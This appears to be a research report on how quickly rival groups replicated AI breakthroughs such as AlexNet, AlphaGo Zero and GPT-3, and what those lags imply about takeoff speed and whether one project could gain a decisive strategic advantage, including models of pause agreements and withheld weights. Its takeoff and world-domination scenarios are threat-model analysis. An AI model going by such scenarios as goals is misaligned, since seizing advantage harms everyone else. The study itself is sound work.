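Cottier estimated how much time and money other groups saved because OpenAI published some details of GPT-3, and how much extra they spent because it left out the rest.

| Item | Did OpenAI publish it? | Estimated effect | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | No | Delayed EleutherAI by 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| Training code | No | Delayed Meta by 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
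| Training text and the code to prepare it | No | Delayed EleutherAI by 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |
| Training settings | Yes | Saved a replicator 8% of total compute | 1% to 20% |

Cottier based his estimate for EleutherAI's code on the repository's history, which showed regular work for more than a year. He guessed that a working example would have saved the team a significant share of that time. A researcher who had trained large models at an AI safety laboratory told him that a group must adapt any code to its own machines, so he did not assume a larger saving. For Meta, he used the 11 weeks covered by its logbook and assumed that a large company depended less on outside code.

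The estimate for the training text is based on even less evidence. EleutherAI reported that removing duplicate documents from one part of its collection took "several days", and Cottier assumed that the whole process took at least ten times as long.

Cottier estimated how much a group would have saved by knowing GPT-3's training settings, such as the learning rate. He first guessed that finding good settings takes 35% of a project's compute, while a researcher at an industry laboratory said about 10%. Cottier gave the researcher's figure three times the weight of his own, which produced 16%. He then halved that, because a group without GPT-3's settings could have started from those of similar models. For a project the size of OPT-175B, he put the saving at about $440,000 ($68,000 to $1.6 million).

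These figures are informed guesses. In one part of the study, Cottier estimates that GPT-3's published settings saved EleutherAI two weeks; in another, he estimates one month. Still, all his central estimates are small compared with lags of 23 months or more. He was also 90% confident that code published a year or more after a model would speed up the leading laboratories by no more than a month, because they already had their own code.

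Secrecy may have hurt the quality of followers' models more than it delayed them, because they could not copy OpenAI's data preparation. Cottier later commented that if he were starting again, he probably would not class OPT-175B as a successful replication. If it was not one, Meta matched the size of GPT-3's training run without fully matching the result, and the fall in cost from $12 million to $1.7 million overstates how much cheaper a true match had become by 2022.

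### Knowing that it works

Some researchers think a breakthrough helps followers mainly by showing that the result is possible. Shevlane reported this argument about GPT-3. OpenAI had kept the model private because it was the hardest part for others to recreate, but some researchers worried about AI risks thought the paper was more dangerous because it showed everyone what scale could achieve.

Several cases fit the view that method details were not what followers needed most. Tencent started work the day after the AlphaGo paper appeared, and DeepSeek soon matched o1-preview although OpenAI had only outlined its method. OpenAI also disclosed much less about GPT-4 than about GPT-3, yet open-weight models took less time to match GPT-4. But by 2023 followers also had more money, better chips and more experience, which could also explain the shorter delay.

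None of these cases shows how much the news of a breakthrough helped followers, apart from the other things they had. Tencent copied the overall design of its system from DeepMind's paper, and DeepSeek already had a strong model that it could add reasoning to. In the 2013 ImageNet contest, several teams fell well short of AlexNet's score even though they knew its method worked.

How much a group gains from news of a breakthrough also depends on its budget. If the news of GPT-3 brought Gopher forward by six months, as Cottier estimated, it roughly halved DeepMind's delay. But for a group with $200,000 facing a four-year wait, hearing about GPT-3 six months later would not have changed when it could afford to match the model.

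The news can still help poorer groups indirectly. Once larger companies believe that a method works, they spend money on it and publish some of what they learn. Cottier calls this a "diffusion cascade". Examples include DeepMind's scaling formula and EleutherAI's text collection, which Meta used in training OPT-175B. Publicity about GPT-3 probably encouraged some of this work, so it may have shortened the wait for groups that could not afford to act on the news.

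## What does a replication lag show about who held the resources?

The number and kind of groups that match a breakthrough indicate how widely the resources for it were held much better than the length of the lag alone. Quick matches by many groups suggest that the resources were common, while a late match by only one or two suggests that they were scarce. The lag alone can mislead because breakthroughs that take less computing power are not always matched sooner. AlexNet took by far the least computing power of the cases with known figures, yet the first match came 11 months after its paper. DeepMind finished a better model than GPT-3 in seven months, and Tencent matched AlphaGo Zero in six.

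The table counts from the publication of each method.

| | AlexNet | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Public | Records of human games, public | None needed | Raw text public, OpenAI's prepared collection private |
| Leader's compute | Two gaming cards for under a week per network | 176 GPUs to play one match | 7,000 to 15,000 TPU-days (for AlphaZero) | About $12 million for the final run |
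| What the leader published | Method and code | Method | Method, without some settings | Method and settings, without weights or software |
| First match | 11 months | 12½ months | 6 months | 7 months, in private |
| Matches within a year | 8 teams, 5 of them from universities | None on the firmer evidence | 2 large companies | 1 company |
| Matches within two years | 16 teams in the 2014 contest | 1 large company, perhaps also a Japanese program | The same 2 companies, probably also a volunteer project | 4 companies or partnerships, perhaps 4 more |

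### Counting holders from matches

The wait for the first match depends on how many groups hold the resources and on how likely each of them is to use them. Suppose that N groups have everything they need, and that each has the same chance r of producing a match in any month. The first match then takes about 1/(N × r) months on average. After t months, the expected number of matches is

N × (1 − (1 − r)^t).

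| Groups with the resources | Chance of a match per group per month | Average wait for the first match | Expected matches after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | about 10 months | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1% | about 10 months | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.1% | about 10 months | 2.4 |

One determined group and a hundred barely interested ones can produce the same lag before the first match. Counting the matches after two years helps distinguish one group with the resources from ten, but not ten from a hundred. The inference is also harder because groups need some months to build anything and their chances of success differ. An analyst therefore has to look at which groups matched the result and what resources they had.

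### Data and computing power in each case

A university group could get all the data and hardware needed to train AlexNet. ImageNet's photographs were available to anyone who registered, and the Toronto team's two graphics cards cost about $500 each when Nvidia released them. Every contestant had the same training data, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) points out, so the eight teams that used convolutional networks in 2013 and still fell short of AlexNet did not lack data. IBM's team used about as many chip-days for training as Toronto had used for each network, so at least some of the eight also had enough computing power and lacked know-how or time instead.

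Human game records were not scarce in Go either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that AlphaGo learned from 30 million positions played by human experts. Facebook's collection from the KGS server had about 170,000 games, or roughly 34 million positions at 200 moves a game. Facebook had about as much data as DeepMind, but its program Darkforest, which had no value network, was much weaker than AlphaGo. Tencent built a value network after DeepMind had published the method, and trained it partly on Tencent's cloud computers.

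AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, so the scarce resource was the computing power for self-play. Cottier's figures for Google's cloud in 2022 imply a rental price of roughly $3 an hour for the kind of GPU Facebook used to train ELF OpenGo. At that price, the training would have cost between $1.3 million and $2.3 million. A university group could have written the program from DeepMind's description, but few such groups could have spent that much on a Go program.

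For GPT-3, text was easier to get than computing power. EleutherAI's volunteers assembled a large text collection but could not borrow enough chips to train a model of GPT-3's size. Engineers who had trained such models were also rare. In late 2022, after DeepMind's scaling formula had cut the compute needed to about a third, Cottier guessed that about 20 more groups would build GPT-3-like models by August 2024, or about 100 if skill were no barrier.

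### Released code and falling prices

A lag can be short because the leader shared its code. Toronto published its training software, and several of the teams that followed used it, so their speed may be due more to the code than to what they already had. But the software mainly replaced skill. A team that used it still needed the graphics cards and training photographs, so its match does show that it had them.

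Some groups that followed AlexNet already had their own GPU tools. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* links the GPU training of Clarifai, the 2013 winner, to a 2011 paper by Matthew Zeiler, the team's only listed member. It also reports that an Amsterdam team trained an image classifier on a GPU for the 2011 contest. That team used hand-designed features and did not try a convolutional network until AlexNet had won.

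Open software helped some of the groups that followed GPT-3 much more than others. AI21 Labs and Meta used Nvidia's Megatron-LM code. DeepMind, the first to match GPT-3, trained Gopher with JAX and Haiku instead, and Google also used JAX for PaLM, according to *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, a part of Cottier's study. Nvidia's code therefore cannot explain the seven-month lag, but it probably helped smaller companies match GPT-3 sooner. Facebook also began its work on replicating AlphaGo Zero with software it already had, the ELF framework, which it first wrote for real-time strategy games, as *Learning to Play* notes.

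Falling prices can also shorten a lag, because more groups can afford to match the original. This cannot have mattered much for AlexNet. If the price of computing halves every 26 months, it falls by about a quarter in 11 months, which would have saved a follower about $250 on two cards. It mattered a great deal for GPT-3, because Meta's final run cost about a seventh as much as OpenAI's. Meta's match shows that it could spend $1.7 million on a training run in 2022, but not that it could have spent $12 million in 2020. DeepMind's match is better evidence of what it could have spent in 2020, because prices had hardly changed in seven months.

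David Wu's program KataGo is harder to classify. At $3 per GPU-hour, its training would have cost about $36,000, which many groups that could not have afforded ELF OpenGo could pay. But most of that saving came from better methods, not cheaper chips. KataGo trained on V100 GPUs, and Facebook was already using 2,000 of them in early 2018. Someone who knew all of Wu's methods could have matched AlphaGo Zero at that time with fewer than 30 V100s.

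The number of groups that had the resources for AlphaGo Zero in 2017 depends on whether know-how counts as a resource. If it does, few groups had them, but if only chips count, hundreds may have, and nobody could have learned that from the replication lag.

### Disbelief and lack of interest

A long lag or a small number of matches can also come from groups that had everything they needed but saw no reason to use it. Computer vision before 2012 is a clear example. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes neural-network pioneers Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who wrote that most computer-vision researchers had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until the 2012 ImageNet contest. Nobody entered a deep-learning system in the contest in 2010 or 2011.

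Google had the chips for something like GPT-3 and a record of spending heavily when it saw a use for them. By Cottier's figures, its 2016 translation system used about 350 times the training compute expected from the trend for language models at the time. Cottier also guessed that at least thousands of companies, and most states, could afford the compute. At most eight other developers matched GPT-3 within two years, so lack of money cannot be the main reason so few did.

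In Go, lack of interest is an even more likely explanation for why few groups matched the breakthrough. A program that beats professionals earns little by itself, and a company that could afford the chips might reasonably have preferred to spend the money elsewhere. The small number of groups that matched it is therefore weak evidence of how many companies had 2,000 GPUs.

One reply is that disbelief should fade once the leader has published, as it did after AlexNet. The 2013 ImageNet contest attracted 24 teams across all its tasks, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined. If few of the 2013 teams had come near AlexNet's score, a lack of resources would have been a natural explanation, because many groups were clearly interested.

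Lack of interest cannot explain why some groups wanted to match a breakthrough and could not. Two such cases point to a shortage of computing power. Gian-Carlo Pascutto could start rebuilding AlphaGo Zero only by pooling other people's computers. EleutherAI was short of chips when it tried to replicate GPT-3, though this is weaker evidence because some members were also reluctant to build a larger open model.

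Comparing DeepMind and Google gives a rough idea of how much interest affects the lag. Both had the resources to surpass GPT-3, but Google took about 11 months longer than DeepMind. If Cottier is right that much of the difference came from attention, interest alone can lengthen a lag by most of a year, which is about as long as the whole first-match lag in each of the four cases. Some of Google's extra delay may be due to skill, though.

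### Whether the resources had lain unused

A fast match can also come from rivals who were already close behind, in which case the resources were already in use. Some of the resources behind AlexNet certainly were. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) described a program for training convolutional networks on GPUs, written at IDSIA, a research institute in Switzerland. The IDSIA team's computer had four Nvidia gaming cards, two of them GTX 580s, the model the Toronto team later used for AlexNet.

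The program cut training from months to days. The networks set new records on three standard tests, with an error of 19.5% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Two other groups had already written GPU programs for convolutional networks, in 2006 and 2009, though both programs were less flexible. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey by Jürgen Schmidhuber, the Swiss paper's last author, dates the combination of GPUs with this kind of network to 2011. It calls the combination one of two techniques that most contest-winning or record-setting deep-learning systems used. Schmidhuber has an obvious interest in his group's priority, but readers can check the January 2011 paper.

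Others had already trained convolutional networks on graphics cards, but Toronto was the first to do so with a collection as large as ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. The ImageNet contest had 1.2 million, which networks such as Clarifai's processed in crops of 224 by 224 pixels, so one pass through them involves about 1,200 times as many pixels.

The contest photographs had been available since 2010, and by January 2011 a small laboratory had suitable cards and a working program. Nobody won the contest with such cards for another 21 months. This delay is good evidence of an overhang, though a narrower one than the story of two gaming cards suggests. It also fits the explanation that researchers doubted deep networks could be trained well, since Cireşan and colleagues remarked that theirs trained successfully "contrary to common belief".

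AlphaGo looks less like an overhang, because Facebook had started a similar program eight months before DeepMind's paper appeared. AlphaGo Zero then ran on thousands of chips that Google had only recently designed. Wu's later results suggest far fewer chips would have been enough, so in hindsight there was an overhang, but DeepMind did not use it.

Cottier estimates that GPT-3 came about 11 months earlier than the trend suggested, with a 90% interval of five to 17 months. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* explains the early date mainly by OpenAI's willingness to spend more on computing than its rivals. On that view, the chips were available and other companies were slower to commit them. But the estimate is too rough to rule out a race in which OpenAI was slightly ahead. Several companies were already building larger language models before GPT-3. DeepMind had started in late 2019,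 Google had its chatbot Meena, and Microsoft held the record for model size until OpenAI broke it.

### Verdicts on the four cases

Four other facts help to separate these explanations. Several matches close together are hard to explain by luck or by one unusually keen rival. The smallest group that succeeded gives a rough idea of how few resources were enough. The price at the time of the breakthrough shows whether a follower could have afforded it then or only after prices fell. Similar work already under way is evidence that the resources were not idle.

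| | Matches close together | Smallest group to match within two years | Price at the time | Similar work under way | Who held the resources | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 8 in one contest | One consultant | About $1,000 for the cards | Yes, on much smaller pictures | Many universities and companies | High |
| AlphaGo | 1 | 13 people at Tencent | Unclear | Yes, at Facebook | At least one other large company | Low |
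| AlphaGo Zero | 2 within about a week | Probably the volunteers of Leela Zero | More than $1 million | Several AlphaGo-style programs | A few large companies, or many volunteers together | Moderate |
| GPT-3 | 5 announcements in five months | A start-up that had raised $34.5 million | About $12 million | Yes, at DeepMind, Google and Microsoft | Perhaps ten to twenty companies | Moderate |

The conclusion about AlexNet is firm because all the tests agree. Eight teams, one of them a single person, matched it at a price almost any research group could pay. The contest published every result on the same day, which exaggerates how close together the matches were. But even if the teams finished at different times during the year, all eight matched AlexNet within 11 months.

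AlphaGo provides little evidence about who held the resources. One company clearly matched it within two years, and a Japanese program may have done so too. Having so few matches could reflect scarce computing power, scarce skill or a general lack of interest in building Go programs. The evidence shows only that DeepMind's resources were not unique.

Tencent and Facebook matched AlphaGo Zero within about a week of each other, so both evidently had enough spare chips. People without a company's chips had to rely on donated GPU time, as *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes for Leela Zero. It is unclear how many other companies had enough chips but never tried.

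For GPT-3, the five announcements between August and December 2021 came from AI21 Labs, Microsoft with Nvidia, Inspur, Baidu and DeepMind. AI21 Labs is the most informative case, because a final training run at GPT-3's price would have taken about a third of all the money it had raised, and a run at Meta's later price about 5%. A well-funded start-up could therefore just about afford a run, but a university would have needed a sponsor. It is fairly certain that computing power and engineers were concentrated in companies. How many companies had enough of both is much less certain, because many that could have paid for a run did not try.

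The clearest pattern across the cases is that the more a breakthrough cost at the time, the larger the smallest group that matched it. A consultant could match AlexNet, volunteers had to pool their computers to match AlphaGo Zero, and matching GPT-3 took a company with tens of millions of dollars. But the cost is known for only three cases, and three cases would fall in this order by chance one time in six.

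### Few cases, chosen because they are famous

Cottier warns in his summary for Rethink Priorities that he often generalised from a few cases in one narrow field, and that counterexamples could overturn some of his conclusions. He suggested studying AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E next to test whether his findings held elsewhere. He also doubted that DeepMind's seven months was typical, because it was an unusually quick response to such a large advance. Adding AlexNet and two Go programs widens the range of fields, but four cases are very few.

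The four lags are also not independent, because a handful of large companies account for most of the quick matches outside image recognition. Facebook, later Meta, tried to follow in both Go cases and again with GPT-3. DeepMind led in Go and was the first to follow GPT-3, and Tencent was the first to match both AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero. If these companies are unusually well equipped or unusually competitive, three of the four lags reflect that.

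Fame distorts the sample in two directions. When several groups reach a result within weeks of one another, nobody remembers it as one group's breakthrough, so the famous cases probably overstate how far ahead leaders usually are. The Swiss GPU networks of 2011 set records and are much less well known than AlexNet, partly because the tests they won were smaller. But fame also attracts followers. Newspapers around the world covered AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, and Tencent's engineers began work the day after the research paper appeared. An advance that attracts less attention may go unmatched for years because nobody tries, and its long lag would not show who had the resources.

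A fairer test would start from a list of results that weren't chosen for their fame, such as every new best score on a fixed set of benchmarks over ten years. It would record which groups tried to match each result, what they spent and how many gave up. ImageNet's results come closest to such a record, because the contest published weak entries as well as strong ones. For Go and GPT-3, almost all the evidence comes from groups that succeeded and wrote about it.

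## How long would a leader keep its advantage if AI progress sped up?

How long a leader would keep its advantage depends on whether copying would speed up as much as research. Suppose a leader starts making progress ten times as fast as before. If its rivals still need six months to match each advance, they are behind by five years of progress at the old speed. If they also copy ten times as fast, they match each advance in about 18 days and are behind by six months of progress at the old speed. Nobody has seen AI progress speed up tenfold, so the evidence consists of past lags, analogies and models with assumed numbers.

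### Takeoff and decisive strategic advantage

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three speeds of takeoff, which the research group AI Impacts lists as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). According to *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, Bostrom expected AI to pass a "crossover" during takeoff, after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself.

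Bostrom also asked whether the first project to go through takeoff would gain a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. In the past technology races he considered, the leader was usually a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. A takeoff lasting days would end before a rival three months behind had begun its own, while one lasting decades would leave time for many projects to go through it together.

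The atomic bomb shows that even a long lead may not be decisive. The American monopoly lasted four years, from the first US test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949, but did not lead to world domination. In the discussion of another reading group post, *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), one commenter thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities early. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing most of its manufacturing capacity to the German invasion.

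An overhang makes a sudden lead more likely, because the first group to work out how to use it can jump ahead without waiting for more chips or data. But its rivals have chips and data too, so the lead lasts only until they can do the same.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a gradual takeoff, calculated in the reading group that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still have fewer resources than the world's armed forces if its productivity rose a thousandfold. He saw more danger in a sudden change in which resources matter. If AI research capacity suddenly became most of what counts, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. He thought this was unlikely, and even less likely if people saw it coming.

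### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Two days after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky used it to reopen an old debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether one small project could improve its AI so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world. Yudkowsky called this "foom". Hanson expected powerful AI to need a lot of accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts. He thought companies would sell these parts to one another, so no single laboratory could get far ahead.

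*AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argues that AlphaGo Zero played better because it discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, and that its design was simpler than its predecessor's. Within two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far beyond human level, without any AI needing to improve itself. Yudkowsky wrote that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, it was either because Google had chips that others could not get or because DeepMind had a "silo of expertise".

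Lacking Google's chips and DeepMind's staff did not hold other groups back for long. Within seven months, three of them had released strong programs of the same kind. Still, the first rival took six months to catch up, while AlphaGo Zero's self-play training took three days. DeepMind could have completed 60 such runs, one after another, in that time.

Hanson replied that computer scientists had already found many simple, general tools that were superhuman at their tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting lines to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. Most real problems, he argued, still required complicated combinations of tools. He accepted that an AI-based economy could grow much faster than today's, but doubted that one small system could outgrow all the others across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy.

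Language models have since weakened Hanson's claim that simple tools would not be enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, commented under Yudkowsky's post that many of the same points applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, where a simple standard design and a lot of computing power beat specialised systems at many tasks. But a simple design also helps rivals, and DeepMind surpassed GPT-3 within seven months using much the same method. The evidence since 2017 therefore supports Yudkowsky's view that a simple method can be very general and Hanson's view that other groups can soon adopt it.

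### Christiano's argument for a gradual takeoff

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world's output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be far faster than past economic growth.

Christiano argues that it is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. If many people are trying and the worse version is nearly as useful, somebody will build it first. The first system with a dramatic new ability should therefore arrive when several developers, only a little behind, already have systems almost as good. Christiano is not certain of this, and gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

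GPT-3 fits his argument fairly well, since several rivals were already building large language models. AlexNet fits less well, because the argument assumes that many people are trying, and before 2012 few computer-vision researchers thought the method was worth trying. AlphaGo is somewhere in between, since Facebook had a similar but much weaker program.

An overhang that persists because of disbelief is therefore an exception to his argument. Such overhangs are probably rarer now than in 2012, since many well-funded companies are looking for the next advance and will try promising methods early.

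### Kokotajlo's case for a lasting lead

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted the gradual picture but argued that one project might still win. He started from Christiano's expectation that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run ten to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thought that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was decisive then, a lead of 0.3 to three years would be decisive at ten to 100 times the speed. He put the chance of a project gaining such a lead at 30% or more.

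Critics had objected that one project would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo answered that it would only have to keep secrets. In his example, each project can use every published idea plus its own unpublished ones. The project with the most unpublished ideas is therefore ahead of each rival, even though the others together discover far more.

That requires secrets to last, and he did not expect leaks and spying to become 10 to 100 times as fast, because people and institutions would work much as they do now. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American bomb project and still needed four more years. He also did not expect the leader to have to sell its ideas, since investors or a parent company could pay its bills for about five years.

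His main illustration contains an arithmetic error. He equated a six-month lead in the fast world with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but multiplying six months by ten and by 100 gives five to 50 years. The measured first-match lags ranged from six to 12½ months. For a lead of that length to be worth 30 years, progress would have to be 60 times as fast for the shortest lag and about 29 times as fast for the longest. The 30-year threshold is itself a guess by somebody who says he is no historian.

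Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, and in January 2021 he wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that his original argument was wrong. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. A leader with 60 secret ideas is six months ahead of rivals who find ten new ideas a month. If the rivals start finding 100 a month, the same 60 ideas put it only 18 days ahead, and it would need 600 to stay six months ahead.

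He compared two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars accelerating on a motorway slip road. The distance between them grows, but a three-second lead stays three seconds. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The leader pulls slightly further ahead in distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks greatly.

Kokotajlo still thought a decisive lead was possible. If one company was doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, he thought that would probably be enough.

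### Lag times speed

The disagreement comes down to one calculation:

lead in old-speed progress = L × s ÷ c.

L is the lag before the speed-up, s is how many times faster the leader now advances, and c is how many times faster rivals now copy. The table uses a six-month lag and a tenfold speed-up.

| How fast rivals copy (c) | Time to match | Leader's progress in that time, at the old speed |
|---|---|---|
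| As before (1) | 6 months | 5 years |
| Twice as fast (2) | 3 months | 2½ years |
| Five times as fast (5) | about 5 weeks | 1 year |
| Ten times as fast (10) | about 18 days | 6 months |

The top row corresponds to Kokotajlo's identical cars, and the bottom row to a leader whose stock of secret ideas stays the same while everybody else speeds up. If most ideas are public, the result is close to the bottom row. It matters a great deal if copying falls even slightly behind the leader's pace. If the leader advances ten times as fast as before and rivals copy only five times as fast, the rivals end up twice as far behind.

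### Whether copying would speed up too

Past lags give mixed evidence about c. The open-match lag was several times shorter for o1-preview than for GPT-3, but o1 was probably easier to match, and the running gap has not steadily declined since mid-2024.

How much faster a follower could catch up depends on which parts of its work AI could speed up. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B covers 78 days, of which the final training run took 33. If AI did everything except that run ten times as fast, the other 45 days would shrink to 4.5 and the project would take 37.5 days, so copying would be only about twice as fast.

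But the leader also has to train its models, so if progress depends on month-long runs, it cannot advance ten times as fast either. The leader would benefit most from delays that only followers face, such as Meta's long wait before it started OPT-175B and EleutherAI's shortage of chips. Better AI would not necessarily have shortened either delay, because Meta's may have depended on the company's priorities and EleutherAI's depended on a sponsor.

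Secrecy could also become more valuable. Rivals can't set out to copy a result they don't know about, and if progress were ten times faster, a year of concealment like Gopher's would hide ten years of progress at the old rate. However, distillation already automates some copying. A leader can stop it by not selling access, but then it loses the income, and whether it could afford that depends on whether investors would be as patient as Kokotajlo guesses.

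Bostrom notes in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that a developer who publishes an idea may still have a brief monopoly on it, because copying it takes time and effort. He also worries that more openness would make the race closer and tempt developers to skip safety measures that slow them down.

The historical lags support an estimate of months at recent speeds. None of them comes from a period when AI was doing most of the research, so they do not show whether the lag would stay at months or shrink to days if progress sped up.

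### A model of a paused leader

A leader could use its advantage to slow down and spend the time on safety. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that Kokotajlo now runs, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo and his co-authors imagine the United States and China being highly transparent with each other about AI research.

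The economist Li Gan tests whether such a deal could hold. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a leading country pauses and a follower may secretly carry on. The follower advances in two ways:

follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × gap.

The gap is the difference in ability between the two countries, and δ is the share of it that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. As the gap narrows, there is less left to learn, so the follower catches up more slowly.

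Gan takes two judgements from the AI Futures Project, that the follower starts six months behind and that it would need about 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. The model then implies that the follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month and that 81% of its initial progress comes from the leader. Nobody has measured that 81% share. In a simpler version of the model that keeps the 12 months, the share is 94% if the follower starts four months behind and 58% if it starts eight months behind.

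The past cases cannot test the claim that catching up with a leader that has stopped making progress takes twice as long as the original lag, because OpenAI and DeepMind kept improving their systems while others caught up with their earlier results.

Gan also assumes that each country's computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause, and that research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later therefore takes less time to catch up. It needs 12 months if it starts at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two. Over those two years its research capacity quadruples but its catch-up time only about halves, largely because Gan keeps δ constant. Kokotajlo made the same assumption about leaks.

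The shorter the catch-up time, the more monitoring the agreement needs. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for keeping the deal, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1.0 for an open race, which is what follows if the other side catches the cheat in time. A 32% chance of being caught is then enough to remove the temptation, because

0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5.

If the follower can catch up in half the time, keeping that chance at 32% takes twice as much monitoring. In Gan's example, from month 18.9 onward, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out a deal even at the start. The AI Futures Project's plan includes a five-year pause, so by these figures it would need much cheaper monitoring or other changes.

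The payoffs are invented, and Gan describes the whole calibration as illustrative. The results also depend heavily on the follower being weak. At the same level of ability, its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed. If the follower had the leader's computing power, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, even starting from six months behind. Gan also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is decisive in itself, even though in the baseline a leader that waited out a three-year pause while the follower cheated would fall behind, restart and still reach the final level of ability first.

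### A model of withheld weights

A leader can also try to keep its advantage by not publishing a model's weights. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that this delays only people who cannot get a similar model another way. A state agency or organised criminal group might steal the weights, distil the model or use a foreign one, while the volunteers who maintain public software may be unable to do any of these.

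Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance of obtaining a substitute at any moment. The rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 12½ and 17 months. These are baseline assumptions, not estimates from past releases. The extra ability that a group gains at time t because of an immediate release is

q × e^(−λt),

where q is how useful the model is to the group and λ is its rate. After a year, about 61% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders would have a substitute anyway. If the model is equally useful to both, release therefore adds more to the defenders, 0.50q compared with 0.39q.

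This does not show that release is better. Amateur attackers have almost no chance of finding a substitute, so release gives them nearly the full benefit of the model. Nobody can recall published weights, either. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to release with minimal restrictions, and finds that each is best under some assumptions.

One of the four gives chosen defenders the model first and publishes it later. The head start helps only if the defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the release date. Suppose the defenders need three months on average and publication comes after six. With Commey's rate for attackers, the defenders succeed about 74% of the time. If attackers need only four months on average, about as long as it took an open model to match o1-preview, that falls to about 55%.

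Faster progress would make differences in delay more important. In the baseline, defenders wait about four and a half months longer than sophisticated attackers. If AI advanced ten times as fast and the waits stayed the same, that difference would equal nearly four years of progress at the old speed.

Given recent history, the weakest assumption is that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. Since 2024, the most likely substitute has often been another developer's open-weight model. Both groups can download such a model on the same day once it is released, though those with few chips may take longer to put it to use.
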